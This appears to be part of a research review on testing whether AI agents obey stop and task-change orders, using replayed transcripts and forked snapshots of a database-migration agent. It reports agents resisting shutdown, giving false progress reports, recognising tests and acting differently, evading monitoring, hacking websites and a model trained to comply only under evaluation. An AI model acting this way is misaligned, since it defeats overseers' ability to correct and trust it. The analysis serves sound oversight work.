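| Model | Stopped, six requests, with check | Stopped, six requests, no check | Stopped, managerial request only, no check | Stopped by the same request planted in data |
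|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 82% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 100% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 100% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 100% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 100% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 100% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 96% | 1 of 32 |

Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check a request trade one failure for the other. Gemini's results fit this well, since it almost always stopped for the operator and usually stopped for the forger too. The last two columns suggest that the trade-off is less strict. With the same wording, Fable 5 stopped for 96% of genuine requests and only one of the 32 planted ones. It could apparently tell a good deal from where the message appeared. It did worse with other wordings, failing to stop in 70% of trials with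 the unsigned budget warning.

The signature check didn't help every model. DeepSeek stopped less often on Terminal-Bench when it had the check, and 20% of its responses there were undecided, so the extra procedure may have hindered it. The benchmark trials also don't show whether an agent would obey a request that failed the check, because every completed check found the request genuine. For the company with the half-moved database, the safest course is to give the agent in the test the same means of checking orders that the live agent has, and to include a few forged orders as well as real ones.

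### How much the replays look like tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Biyani and colleagues therefore asked two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to judge how likely each transcript was to have come from an evaluation. Each judge answered five versions of the question on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged the answers.

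The benchmark recordings already looked like tests before any shutdown request arrived. SWE-bench scored 0.920 when the judges could not see the shutdown request and the agent's response, and 0.948 when they could. Terminal-Bench scored 0.973 and 0.975. The developer sessions rose from 0.430 to 0.788, so the shutdown request was itself a strong hint that the session was a test.

The two judges gave high scores even to transcripts of real use, which averaged 0.807 in a separate collection, compared with 0.966 for known evaluations. By that standard, a score of 0.788 means that a replayed developer session with a shutdown request looks about as test-like as ordinary work. The two collections differ in other ways, so the similar scores could be partly luck. Scores fell from 0.85 to 0.74 when the request came late in a session, perhaps because the judges had more real work to read first.

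These are the opinions of outside readers, and the agent under test may notice more or less than they do. Still, they are a reason to prefer an operator's own saved sessions over benchmark recordings. The migration agent's transcript, with its real table names and awkward customer records, should look less like a test than a standard bug-fixing exercise does.

### What the first response leaves out

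Most ShutdownMod trials end at the agent's first response, or at its second if it asked for a signature check, so they mainly show whether the agent chooses to stop the old task. They can't show whether the migration agent would also have shut down its background job. An agent that promises to stop but carries on two steps later would also pass.

As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that prevents the order from being sent would also pass, so the false progress note would go unnoticed here too. The study also tests only whether an agent resists to protect goals given in its instructions, and an agent that had picked up some other goal in training might resist more.

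The method also doesn't work on every saved session. The researchers left out developer sessions that contained images or compacted histories, in which the harness has replaced older messages with a summary to save space. They also required a single task prompt and between 8 and 60 tool calls. An agent that has moved records for a day could easily have a compacted history. Its operator could still replay the summary if the harness saved the exact input the model received at each step, but a log of the original messages alone wouldn't be enough.

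Using a history written by another agent raises a further doubt, because a model may be less attached to finishing work it didn't do, or may notice that the earlier messages are not in its own style. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives some evidence of how large this effect is in ordinary conversations. At OpenAI, they took chats from one model's public use, cut them after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply, mainly to forecast how it would behave after release. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies when continuing its own earlier conversations with its replies when continuing GPT-5.2's, and the rates of the tracked kinds of misbehaviour differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The two sets of chats also came from different users and months, so authorship may account for only part of the difference.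 None of the tracked misbehaviours was a refusal to stop, but an error of that size would make a true refusal rate of 2% appear as 5% or 0.8%.

An operator can avoid the problem by using the agent's own transcripts. Where that isn't possible, one check is to ask the model whether it wrote all of its earlier messages. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this question on eight models in several wordings. The question has to come after the trial, since asking it first would alert the model that something was odd.

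### Inserting a new task instead of a stop

None of the six requests gives the agent anything else to do. Adding "and write a report on last month's complaints" is easy, but scoring the response is harder. ShutdownMod treats a further task command as a sign that the agent has ignored the order. An obedient agent with a new task should also issue commands, so the scorer has to tell which task they belong to. If the migration agent's next command looks up customers in the old database, it could be starting batch 41 or counting complaints.

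The closest existing work lets the agent continue and scores the final result. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) recorded agents doing jobs on working copies of websites, replayed each run to a set point, normally 60% of the way through, and inserted a user message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. When the message was a correction, agents that never received it almost always failed the corrected task. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed it more than half the time within about fifteen further actions. In *AgentChangeBench*, Rana, Man and colleagues (2025) earlier measured how well agents followed a customer whose goal changed during a conversation. Recovery rates on airline bookings ranged from 48.6% for a Gemini model to 92.2% for GPT-4o.

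Both studies measure skill, so an agent that understood the new request and declined it would get the same score as one that clicked the wrong button. The agent also had every reason to accept the changes in these studies, since the user only wanted the job done properly. An agent may be less willing to accept a task change that requires it to abandon work it was told to finish. The design could still be adapted by replacing the correction with an unrelated job and reading the failures to see which were refusals.

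The wording of the task change could come from real sessions. Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted their agents in 4.5% of turns, and they classed some developers as "mind changers" who redirected the work partway through. Messages like theirs would sound more natural in a test than a formal shutdown notice, at least for coding agents. These developers are early adopters who chose to publish their logs, so they may work differently from a company's database team.

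### Continuing the replay with invented tool results

To show what an agent does after its first response, the replay has to return results for the agent's commands. Williams and colleagues needed to do this for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can make hundreds of tool calls in one job. Rebuilding every outside system was often impractical, and running an unreleased model on the real ones could cause the damage they were trying to predict. They used a tool simulator, a second language model that reads each command and writes what the real tool would plausibly have returned.

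A simulator with nothing to go on has to guess, so they gave theirs four sources of information:

- The original conversation. If the agent repeats a command from the recording, the simulator can return the recorded result, including any error that occurred at the time.
- The code as it stood at that point in the job, in a sealed container. The simulator can run commands there and report what actually happens, as long as they don't need the network.
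- A searchable collection of past commands and results from other conversations, which gives the simulator examples of what each tool normally returns.
- Read-only access to network services, so that it can look up what a request would probably have returned.

The researchers tested the result on recordings of OpenAI employees' work, drawn from a set of about 120,000 for which they had the full state of the code. A judge built on GPT-5.4 saw the shared beginning of a session and two continuations, and had to pick the real one over the simulated one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the four sources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. Each source helped on its own, and the gains seemed to add up.

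That improvement is impressive but has some limits. The simulator was also built on GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might spot flaws that this judge missed. The test measures whether results look real, and a plausible result can still be false. If the migration agent asks how many customers are left in the old database, 20,000 and 21,000 look equally convincing, but only one lets the agent correctly report where it stopped.

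Coding also suits this approach unusually well, because the container can actually run most commands. But the migration agent's commands mostly go to two databases. After a simulated deletion, the simulator would have to track which 500 customers were gone and keep every later answer consistent with that. Read-only access to the live database would help with the layout of the tables, but it would show today's customers instead of the customers as they were at the point where the old transcript was cut.

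Unlike an ordinary replay, one with an inserted task change would be least realistic for the agents that do as they are told. Williams and colleagues note that the original conversation is less useful when the new run departs from it, and an agent that accepts a new task has to depart from it. If the migration agent ignores the order and moves the next batch, the recording contains the real results of that step. But if it obeys and starts on the complaints report, it will ask for data that the original run never touched, and the simulator will have to invent more of the answers.

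## Third view: no copy can carry the safety claim alone

Even tests on a perfect copy can miss an agent that would resist orders on the live system. Suppose the migration agent would resist some live orders but accepts any order it believes to be a test. If it recognises its forks as tests, it will accept the order on all sixty, just as an agent that never resists would. The earlier figure of a 95% chance that sixty runs catch an agent that refuses 5% of the time assumed that the agent behaves the same on a fork as on the live system.

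Someone who holds this view doubts how much a clean result on a fork supports the safety claim, but can still want to test on forks. If the agent refuses the changed task on a fork, the operator has a good reason to keep it away from the live databases until someone has explained the refusal.

### What sixty acceptances are worth

Some invented numbers give a sense of scale. Before testing, the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is a resister, which resists 20% of live orders but accepts every order it recognises as a test. Otherwise, the agent accepts everything. If a resister recognises 95% of forks, its chance of accepting on any one fork is

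0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.99

and its chance of accepting sixty times in a row is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. An agent that never resists would do so with certainty. Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how well it predicted the result, gives a new chance that the agent is a resister:

(0.10 × 0.547) / (0.10 × 0.547 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 5.7%

So if a resister would recognise 95% of the forks, sixty clean runs cut the operator's 10% estimate that the agent is a resister by less than half. If a resister would recognise only half of the forks, it would accept the changed task on each one with probability 0.9, and sixty acceptances lower the 10% to about 0.02%. At 95% recognition, the operator would need about 630 forks to reach 0.02%. The 10% is a guess, but whatever the starting estimate, sixty acceptances divide the odds that the agent is a resister by about 1.8 at 95% recognition and by more than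 500 at 50%.

Both results assume that the forks are independent, meaning that recognising one doesn't change the agent's chance of recognising the next. That is unlikely for forks of one snapshot. They start with the same context, and usually with the same database addresses and wording of the order, so a clue that gives one away is present in all sixty. In the extreme case, the agent recognises either all of them or none. The table gives the chance that the agent is a resister after sixty acceptances, starting from 10%.

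| How the operator makes the sixty forks | Resister recognises 95% | Resister recognises 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One snapshot, recognition fully shared | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Six snapshots with ten forks each, recognition shared within each snapshot | 7.8% | 0.3% |
| Sixty fully independent forks | 5.7% | 0.02% |

Real forks of one snapshot probably fall between the first row and the last, because the model's output is partly random and it may notice a clue on one run and miss it on another. Taking more snapshots helps only with clues that vary between them. If every fork connects to a database whose name ends in "-branch", the agent can recognise them all, whatever stage of the job they come from.

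The recognition rate in this calculation is also the resister's own, which may be higher than the rate researchers measure in well-behaved models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's latest safety assessment, the blogger thezvi argues that test recognition undermines behavioural tests much more if the model really is dangerous. One possible reason, raised by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is that unwanted goals may survive training only in models that are good at evading oversight. If so, the resisters that reach an operator would tend to be those best at spotting a test.

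However, the example assumes the worst case for how recognizing a test affects a model's answers. A model can notice that it is in a test and still answer exactly as it would have otherwise, in which case the results from the forks are just as informative as if it hadn't noticed.

### The formal version

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a related limit that doesn't depend on any starting probability. Let θ be a hypothesis about how an agent behaves in every possible situation. It fixes π_θ(a | h, z), the probability that the agent takes action a after a history of events h, given a cue z about whether it is being tested. The proof has three assumptions:

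1. The evaluator sees the agent's behaviour only on a finite set of histories, H_E, out of all possible histories H.
2. Some of the hypotheses allow the agent's action to depend on the cue z.
3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, give the same behaviour on H_E and different behaviour outside it.

Then for every set of results D that the test could produce,

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

and no test confined to H_E can tell which hypothesis is true. The proof is short. The probability of a test transcript depends on the evaluator's moves, the cues and the agent's choices, and all of these have the same probabilities under both hypotheses. Running the same test more often doesn't help.

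The theorem's conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which comes close to stating it outright. The same assumption would apply equally to a bridge that engineers have tested with a finite number of lorries. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, and accepts that tests can find failures and measure how well an agent complies under the tested conditions. The theorem also doesn't give the probability of θ′, which the 10% in the calculation represents.

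Test recognition makes θ′ more plausible, because an agent that can recognise a test can behave differently outside it. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that must cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another relies on the guardrails to find its way and falls in without them. A third treats missing guardrails as a sign that the test is over and takes a risky shortcut. All three can pass the test. The second agent shows that an agent can pass and then fail in real use without planning to deceive anyone. The migration agent might likewise stop readily on a fork just because a database branch looks unimportant.

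Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave this way, using only ordinary training on examples. The model complied perfectly when its prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and its behaviour changed when the signal was only implicit. Because the training was deliberate, the experiment shows that such a model can exist, but not how often one arises by accident.

A second result is more useful for designing tests. It limits how far behaviour in a test can differ from behaviour in real use:

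V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

V is the largest possible difference between the fork and the live system in the probability of any action. I(Z; R) is the mutual information between what the agent observes, Z, and which setting it is in, R, or roughly how much its observations reveal about the setting. Suppose the agent's best guess about whether it is on a fork is right 55% of the time in both settings, compared with 50% by chance. The mutual information is then about 0.005 (in natural units), and the agent's resistance rates in the two settings can differ by at most about 10 percentage points. If its guesses are right 90% of the time, the limit is about 86 points, which rules out very little.

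Better copies therefore make a clean result more trustworthy. But to rule out a gap of more than 2 points, the operator would need forks that the agent can identify no more than 51% of the time.

### Realistic tests alongside other evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the catastrophic harm the company's models could cause. Its section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers would reject) lists four limitations, including that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company acknowledges that its ways of measuring this awareness are imperfect, and that the problem could weaken behavioural tests as evidence.

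Anthropic has responded partly by making its tests more realistic. Kumari reports that the company builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure, which is close to combining a replayed conversation with a copied environment. But Anthropic also intends to keep arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models while they do real work.

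In the report, Anthropic uses four kinds of evidence to argue that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is widespread and unnoticed: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment that tests their behaviour. If the models recognised the assessment as a test, the other evidence would still give the claim some support.

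An agent that resists only when it is confident it isn't being tested is a harder case. Anthropic separately considers misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances, and is less confident that the harm from it is low. As thezvi points out, one such circumstance could be that the model is confident it is not in a test.

The parallel arguments are also less independent than they look. Several depend on the claim that the models are bad at acting against oversight without leaving evidence, and thezvi objects that the evidence for this claim also comes partly from evaluations. Monitoring also has gaps. According to thezvi, models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger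 "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, had similar doubts about the tests when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with the report about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

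The company with the half-moved database can't repeat Anthropic's analysis of the model's training, but it can monitor its own agent. A small program outside the agent's control could count deletions in the old database and raise an alarm if any happen after a stop order. This alarm would work whether or not the agent had recognised its forks, but only after the first forbidden deletion. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* likewise recommends stronger safeguards after release, because models can tell tests from real use.

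### Watching real changes of task

People often redirect agents mid-task, and each redirection is a small, unstaged test of whether the agent accepts a changed task. The developer sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected contain many such redirections. The session records include the user's messages, the agent's replies and its tool calls, so a reader can check what an agent did after its user changed the goal.

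According to a language model's labels, a "mind changer" appeared in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote almost all the code and 8.0% of the others, or roughly a thousand sessions in all. The researchers also labelled messages that corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. None of their labels records whether the agent accepted a new goal, so someone would have to add that from the transcripts.

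This looks feasible. Baumann and colleagues report that Transluce, a research organisation, has already searched the sessions for other misbehaviour and found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of them. Interruptions are less useful than messages, because an interruption usually halts the agent through the harness, whether or not the agent would have stopped when asked. About 69% of the data comes from one product, Anthropic's Claude Code, so here too an operator would do better with its own logs.

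In the invented example, live evidence is far stronger than evidence from forks. A resister accepts a live order 80% of the time, so it would accept three in a row with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. Three live acceptances would lower the operator's estimate from 10% to about 5.4%, slightly further than sixty acceptances on forks would at 95% recognition. Ten live acceptances would lower it to about 1.2%.

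### Live trials with a person ready to take over

If the logs contain too few changes of task, the operator can create some where little can go wrong. The operator could give the migration agent its stop order before the first batch, when every customer is still in the old database. The order should be one the operator wants carried out. If the company needs the complaints report anyway, nobody has to tell the agent afterwards that it was a test, and its notes will record only an ordinary change of plan.

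The person standing by needs to be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. For the migration, that means being able to revoke the agent's database password and shut down any background job it has started. The operator should also decide beforehand what will trigger this, such as any deletion after the order. A trial like this can still look staged to the agent. Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that models may understand how people monitor them better than researchers believe. An agent that notices someone watching may behave as carefully as it would on a fork.

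Supporters of copying can fairly reply that ordinary redirections carry low stakes, so they reveal little about how an agent would respond to the changes it has most reason to resist. A developer who asks for a different approach still wants the software finished, unlike an operator who abandons a migration with one batch left. If a resister accepts every ordinary change and resists only 20% of the high-stakes ones, a thousand ordinary acceptances would leave the operator's 10% unchanged. Santos-Grueiro's theorem also applies, because a log of low-stakes changes is another finite set of histories.

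The reply is weaker for simpler failures. An agent that keeps working because it is fixated on its first instruction, or because it misunderstands a stop command, may well do the same when the stakes are low, and live logs would catch it. Live logs are weakest against an agent that chooses when to resist. An operator can safely give such an agent the high-stakes order on a fork, but it may recognise the test. Live logs of ordinary work may avoid that problem, but they rarely include a high-stakes order. An agent that resists only when the stakes are high and it believes the situation is real could pass both the forked test and a review of the live logs, so the operator still needs to be able to cut off its access to the databases.

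## Does a restored copy continue as the original would?

In the calculations about test recognition, a fork differed from the live system only in what the agent believed about it. Real forks can also differ because the copying was incomplete. A fork might start with an expired login, or its tools might fail at different times from the live system's, and either could change what the agent does next.

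### Three meanings of a faithful copy

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, separate three properties of a copy. Restoration means the copy starts in the same state as the original. Exact replay means the copy then takes exactly the same steps as the original when both receive the same random numbers. Distributional replay means many copies, each with its own random numbers, produce outcomes in the same proportions as the original would if it could run many times.

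A task-change test usually needs distributional replay, because the operator wants to know how often the migration agent would accept the order at record 20,000. The model's output is partly random, so exact replay would reproduce only one of the answers the live agent might have given. Exact replay suits questions about a single event, such as whether the agent would still have refused on Tuesday if its last query had succeeded.

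If each fork has the same chance q of accepting as the live agent, the share of forks that accept equals q on average. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves a general version of this for training language models. The proof holds even if the forks are not independent of one another, as long as the choice of fork point depends only on the original run. An operator who tries several snapshots and reports the one with the best results breaks that condition.

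Independence matters for the margin of error. With k independent forks, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(q(1 − q) / k)

For q = 0.95 and sixty independent forks, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points. If the forks share so much that they always give the same answer, they provide only as much information as one run, and the standard error is about 22 points.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes this kind of sampling. The method starts with eight continuations from each selected point, each with a fresh seed (the number a program starts from when generating random numbers), and puts a confidence interval around the share that succeed. Calculated the same way, the interval for eight acceptances out of eight is compatible with a refusal rate of up to 32%, and the interval for sixty out of sixty with up to 6%.

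### Identical snapshots that continued differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether snapshots that look identical lead to identical runs. They used AgentCE-Bench, a set of simulated tasks that involve filling hidden slots in a grid. Instead of a language model, a fixed script containing the right answers made the tool calls and retried failed calls up to ten times per slot. The tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other. The researchers saved 24 states, taken one-third and two-thirds of the way through six kinds of task with few or many slots to fill.

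The researchers checked the snapshots with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it almost certainly changes if the data changes. In preliminary checks with tool failures switched off, five copies restored from each of 108 states had matching hashes. The researchers also made 45 deliberate edits to snapshots, and the hash changed every time.

With tool failures switched on, copies with matching hashes often continued differently from the live run. The table shows in how many of the 24 states the runs diverged.

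| Comparison | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Live run and a second run from the start, same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot with its place in the random numbers saved | 0 | 0 |
| Final scores, in any of these comparisons | 0 | 0 |

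The snapshots had left out one piece of state, the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. A program's random numbers usually come from a sequence determined by the seed, and in this environment the next number determined whether each tool call failed. The live run had used part of its sequence by the time of the snapshot, but a restored copy started again from the beginning, so its tools failed at different moments. All five copies restarted from the same point, so they matched one another in every state. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, the divergence disappeared.

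The final scores didn't reveal the problem, because the script retried after each failure and every run ended with the same result. An operator who checks only whether forks of the migration agent eventually finish the job could miss a similar fault.

After seeing their first results, the researchers added the comparison among copies and the version with a separate seed for each state. In the original version, which used one seed throughout, the restored snapshots diverged in 18 and 24 states. The exact counts therefore deserve some caution, but the explanation looks solid because restoring the one missing item removed every divergence.

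For a task-change test, agreement among the copies may be a bigger problem than their divergence from the live run. In an earlier experiment without fixed seeds, restored copies diverged from the live run in 11 and 19 states, while a second live run diverged from the first in 13 and 18. The restored copies were therefore about as close to the live run as the second live run was. This is the expected result if replay is distributional, although the experiment wasn't designed to establish that it is.

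Forks that share a seed draw the same random numbers, so they all meet the same random failures. Suppose the migration agent's database calls fail 5% of the time. The chance that none of its first ten calls fails is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If sixty forks each had their own seed, about 24 would meet at least one failure in those calls. If they shared a seed, there is about a 60% chance that none would, and the operator would then learn nothing about how the agent handles a stop order just after a failed deletion. The operator should therefore save the random number generator's position to check the copying, then give each fork its own seed for the test.

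### Compare an unaltered fork with the live run first

Testers should compare an unaltered fork with the live run before comparing altered forks with unaltered ones. For example, a snapshot might lose the background job that deletes old records. The unaltered forks would keep migrating and the forks told to stop would stop cleanly, so the order would seem to work. But the live agent would also have had to shut down the deletion job. Comparing the two groups of forks can't reveal this problem because both lack the job. Comparing an unaltered fork with the live run can, because deletions continue between the agent's commands only in the live run.

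This control produces a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with an unaltered reference run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to set the required rate in advance and to count failed restorations. They found no such certificate in the earlier methods they reviewed, which alter an agent's history and continue from there. A certificate covers only the parts of the system that the reference run used. If the migration script never sends email, for example, the certificate doesn't show whether the copied email program works like the original.

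An operator can first check a fork without running the model. The harness records the live agent's commands and their results as it moves batch 41, and a program then repeats the commands on an unaltered fork and compares the results. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a study of how agents recover from their own mistakes, uses similar checks. Before a model acts, the study's software compares the restored state with recorded tool outputs, database values or hashes. In one of the study's three environments, the researchers excluded 15 candidate states that failed the check.

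Leaving out bad copies is sensible, but it can bias the sample. An agent partway through a database change may be hard to restore, and that may also be when it has the most reason to object to stopping. If the operator tests only moments when the agent can be copied cleanly, the acceptance rate applies only to those moments.

The model may also be unable to continue after a successful restoration. In 49 of 5,748 runs that Dokme and colleagues used, the software serving the model rejected the restored history or the model returned no message. They counted these runs as failures to recover but reported them separately. In a task-change test, such runs should count as no result, because the agent had no chance to accept or refuse the change.

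The next step is to let the model choose its own actions on unaltered forks. The live agent supplies only one continuation from each snapshot, so the operator needs several snapshots. The operator can make 19 unaltered forks from each snapshot and count something relevant in each run, such as how many checks the agent makes before it deletes a batch. If the forks behave like the live agent, the live count should be the highest of the twenty for about one snapshot in twenty, ignoring ties. If the live count is the highest for most snapshots, something in the copying is changing the agent's behaviour.

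Showing that two success rates are close takes far more runs than finding a broken copy. Pakhomov and Nijkamp planned a study of agents' success rates with 288 pairs of states and three runs per condition, which they estimated could detect differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points. Establishing that two rates were within 5 points of each other would take roughly 1,500 effective pairs. Few operators will pay for that on every job, so the check that doesn't use the model is a good place to start. It can find a missing file or a lost login in a single run.

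### What could differ in the database example

| Difference | What could happen on the fork | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | If the operator restores a 31 October snapshot on 1 November, "last month's complaints" means a different month | Set the fork's clock to the time of the snapshot |
| Login | The agent's temporary access has expired, so its first query fails | Give the fork a new login with equivalent permissions on the database copies |
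| Open connection | The old database has discarded an unfinished change because the connection closed | Check for unfinished changes before taking the snapshot |
| Cache | A program answers from old data in its memory | Clear the cache and look up a record with a known value |
| Other users | Customers change their details in the live database but not in the branch | Compare the first few steps, or apply the same changes to both |

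Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into the cache problem in AppWorld, a simulated collection of personal apps. They copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using the databases it already had in memory. It gave no error message, and they found the fault only by checking the restored data. After they reset the cached databases, five copies gave identical results in each of five short scripted tasks.

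Another approach is to reduce the state that must be copied. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software agents, bans background processes and waits for each command to finish, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk. This makes forking simpler, but a task-change test would need the live agent to follow the same rule. Otherwise the fork would be missing the kind of background job that the operator wants to see the agent shut down.

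A snapshot can also be accurate but out of date. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a consistent snapshot may contain a plan whose assumptions no longer hold. If the company changed its website on Wednesday to search both databases, a fork made from Tuesday's snapshot might still object that stopping would make customers disappear. That objection accurately reflects the agent's state on Tuesday, but it doesn't reliably predict how the live agent would respond on Thursday.

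In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) propose tracking such differences as part of a testing method they call an Agentic Living Lab. Before interpreting the results, the tester lists the differences and marks each as harmless, a caveat or fatal to the comparison. The mark can depend on what is being tested. A fork with no new customers may be fine for testing whether the agent stops copying, but useless for testing whether it warns new customers about the interruption.

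Wang and colleagues use the term counterfactual fork for a run that starts from a frozen digital state and changes one declared factor. In a task-change test, that factor is the new order. They caution that a fork doesn't establish cause and effect by itself, since the tester still has to repeat runs and control other differences. For replaying a deterministic record, they require the same events to lead to a state with the same hash, but they don't require the model to produce the same words. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's result shows that matching hashes aren't enough to predict what happens next.

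The Living Lab paper offers a method and invented examples but no experiments testing how well the method works. It also points out that nobody can fork the physical world. A fork of the migration can include every customer's record, but it can't reproduce the customers' complaints if their real records were deleted.

### Hosted models vary between identical calls

Even if the copy restores every file and database, the model may reply differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent byte-identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of four repeated calls gave the same reply. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

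A seed controls only how the system picks among possible next words. The probabilities themselves can shift slightly because a server processes many customers' requests together, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). The size of the group can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and rounding then gives slightly different totals. Providers can prevent this, but in one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output cut the server's throughput by 56%. A request may also go to a different processor each time, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025).

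Caching can also make a fork behave differently from the original. A model server often saves its calculations for text it has already processed, so it doesn't repeat them each time an agent sends its growing transcript. The live agent may reuse those calculations while a fork on another server starts without them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of reuse on eighty tool-using tasks, with small open models that always chose the most probable next word. Without reuse, repeated runs matched exactly. Reuse changed the course of 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the model and software. Restoring the saved calculations made cached runs repeat exactly, but they still differed from runs that calculated everything afresh.

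These differences rule out exact replay on many hosted models, but they may still allow distributional replay. In the same study, one model answered 453 of 500 maths questions correctly without reuse and 459 with it, a difference small enough to be chance, although some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that noise had negligible effects on probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant effects on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Noise should therefore affect an agent that almost always accepts the order less than one that is close to undecided.

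Repeated runs address this kind of noise. Akewar and Ranjan could not control the seed in their coding-agent experiments, so the difference between a single pair of runs could change sign. They repeated unstable cases and kept the inconsistent results. The operator of the migration agent should likewise compare groups of altered and unaltered forks, since a single pair may differ by chance.

A change of model is more serious, because running more forks can't correct for it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may replace a model without changing its name. Sixty forks run on Friday might then test a different model from the one that ran the live job on Tuesday. The operator can request a dated version where one exists, record any version code the provider returns, and run the forks close to the time of the live job.

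### Whether the mismatch changes the answer

None of these studies measured whether a copying fault changes a model's decision to accept a new task. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's main experiment used no model, and they say the effect on model-driven behaviour is unmeasured. A different pattern of tool failures might make the migration agent more or less willing to stop, or have no effect.

An operator could test one suspected fault at a time by introducing it into half of the forks and giving all of them the same order. With sixty forks in each half, the comparison would usually detect a rise in refusals from 5% to about 22%, but would probably miss a rise to 10%.

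## Can a forked test be kept from acting on the outside world?

The more faithful a fork is, the more damage it can do. A good copy of the migration agent has the original's password, addresses and half-finished plan. Forking copies the agent but not the company, its customers or its email system. If the fork can reach them, its emails arrive and its deletions take effect, and the service that receives a request may be unable to distinguish the fork from the original.

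### Restored agents that act twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in agents that restart after a crash. In one example, an agent transfers $500, crashes while confirming the receipt, and restarts from a snapshot taken before the transfer. It has no record of the payment, so it tries to pay again. Many services catch repeats by checking a reference number on each request, which works for an ordinary program because it resends the same request. A language model writes the request again and may generate a new number, in which case the bank processes a second payment.

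Zheng and colleagues tried this with one model and a simulated bank, cloud provider and approval service. All ten restored runs repeated an action that the agent had already taken, compared with none of ten runs without a restore. They also collected complaints about repeated actions and related faults from users of 12 agent frameworks. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a case caused by the timing of the snapshot. The framework saved its state only at the end of each step. When a step failed after the payment but before the save, the agent went back to a state in which the user had approved the payment but it had not yet been made, so the agent paid a second time on the same approval.

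In these experiments, a restored run replaced the original instead of running beside it as a fork does, and none of them tested a changed task on a fork. Applying the results to forks is therefore an inference, but the mechanism is the same, and two copies working at once can duplicate an action even without a crash. The research is also at an early stage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between jobs, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll an agent back.

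### Routes from the fork to the live system

Even if the operator points the fork's settings at copies of the two databases, the live addresses are still in the agent's context from forty earlier batches, and the password still works on the live databases. If a query to a copy fails, the agent may try the address it used before, without intending to resist. The fork therefore needs a new login that the live databases reject. A separate login also makes leaks visible, because with a shared password a deletion by the fork looks like one by the live agent.

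Old approvals are another kind of credential. Suppose a manager must approve each batch of deletions with a single-use code. A snapshot taken between the approval and the deletion contains a code that the live agent has since used. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the service checked only that the code was genuine. When the service kept a list of used codes, it rejected every attempt.

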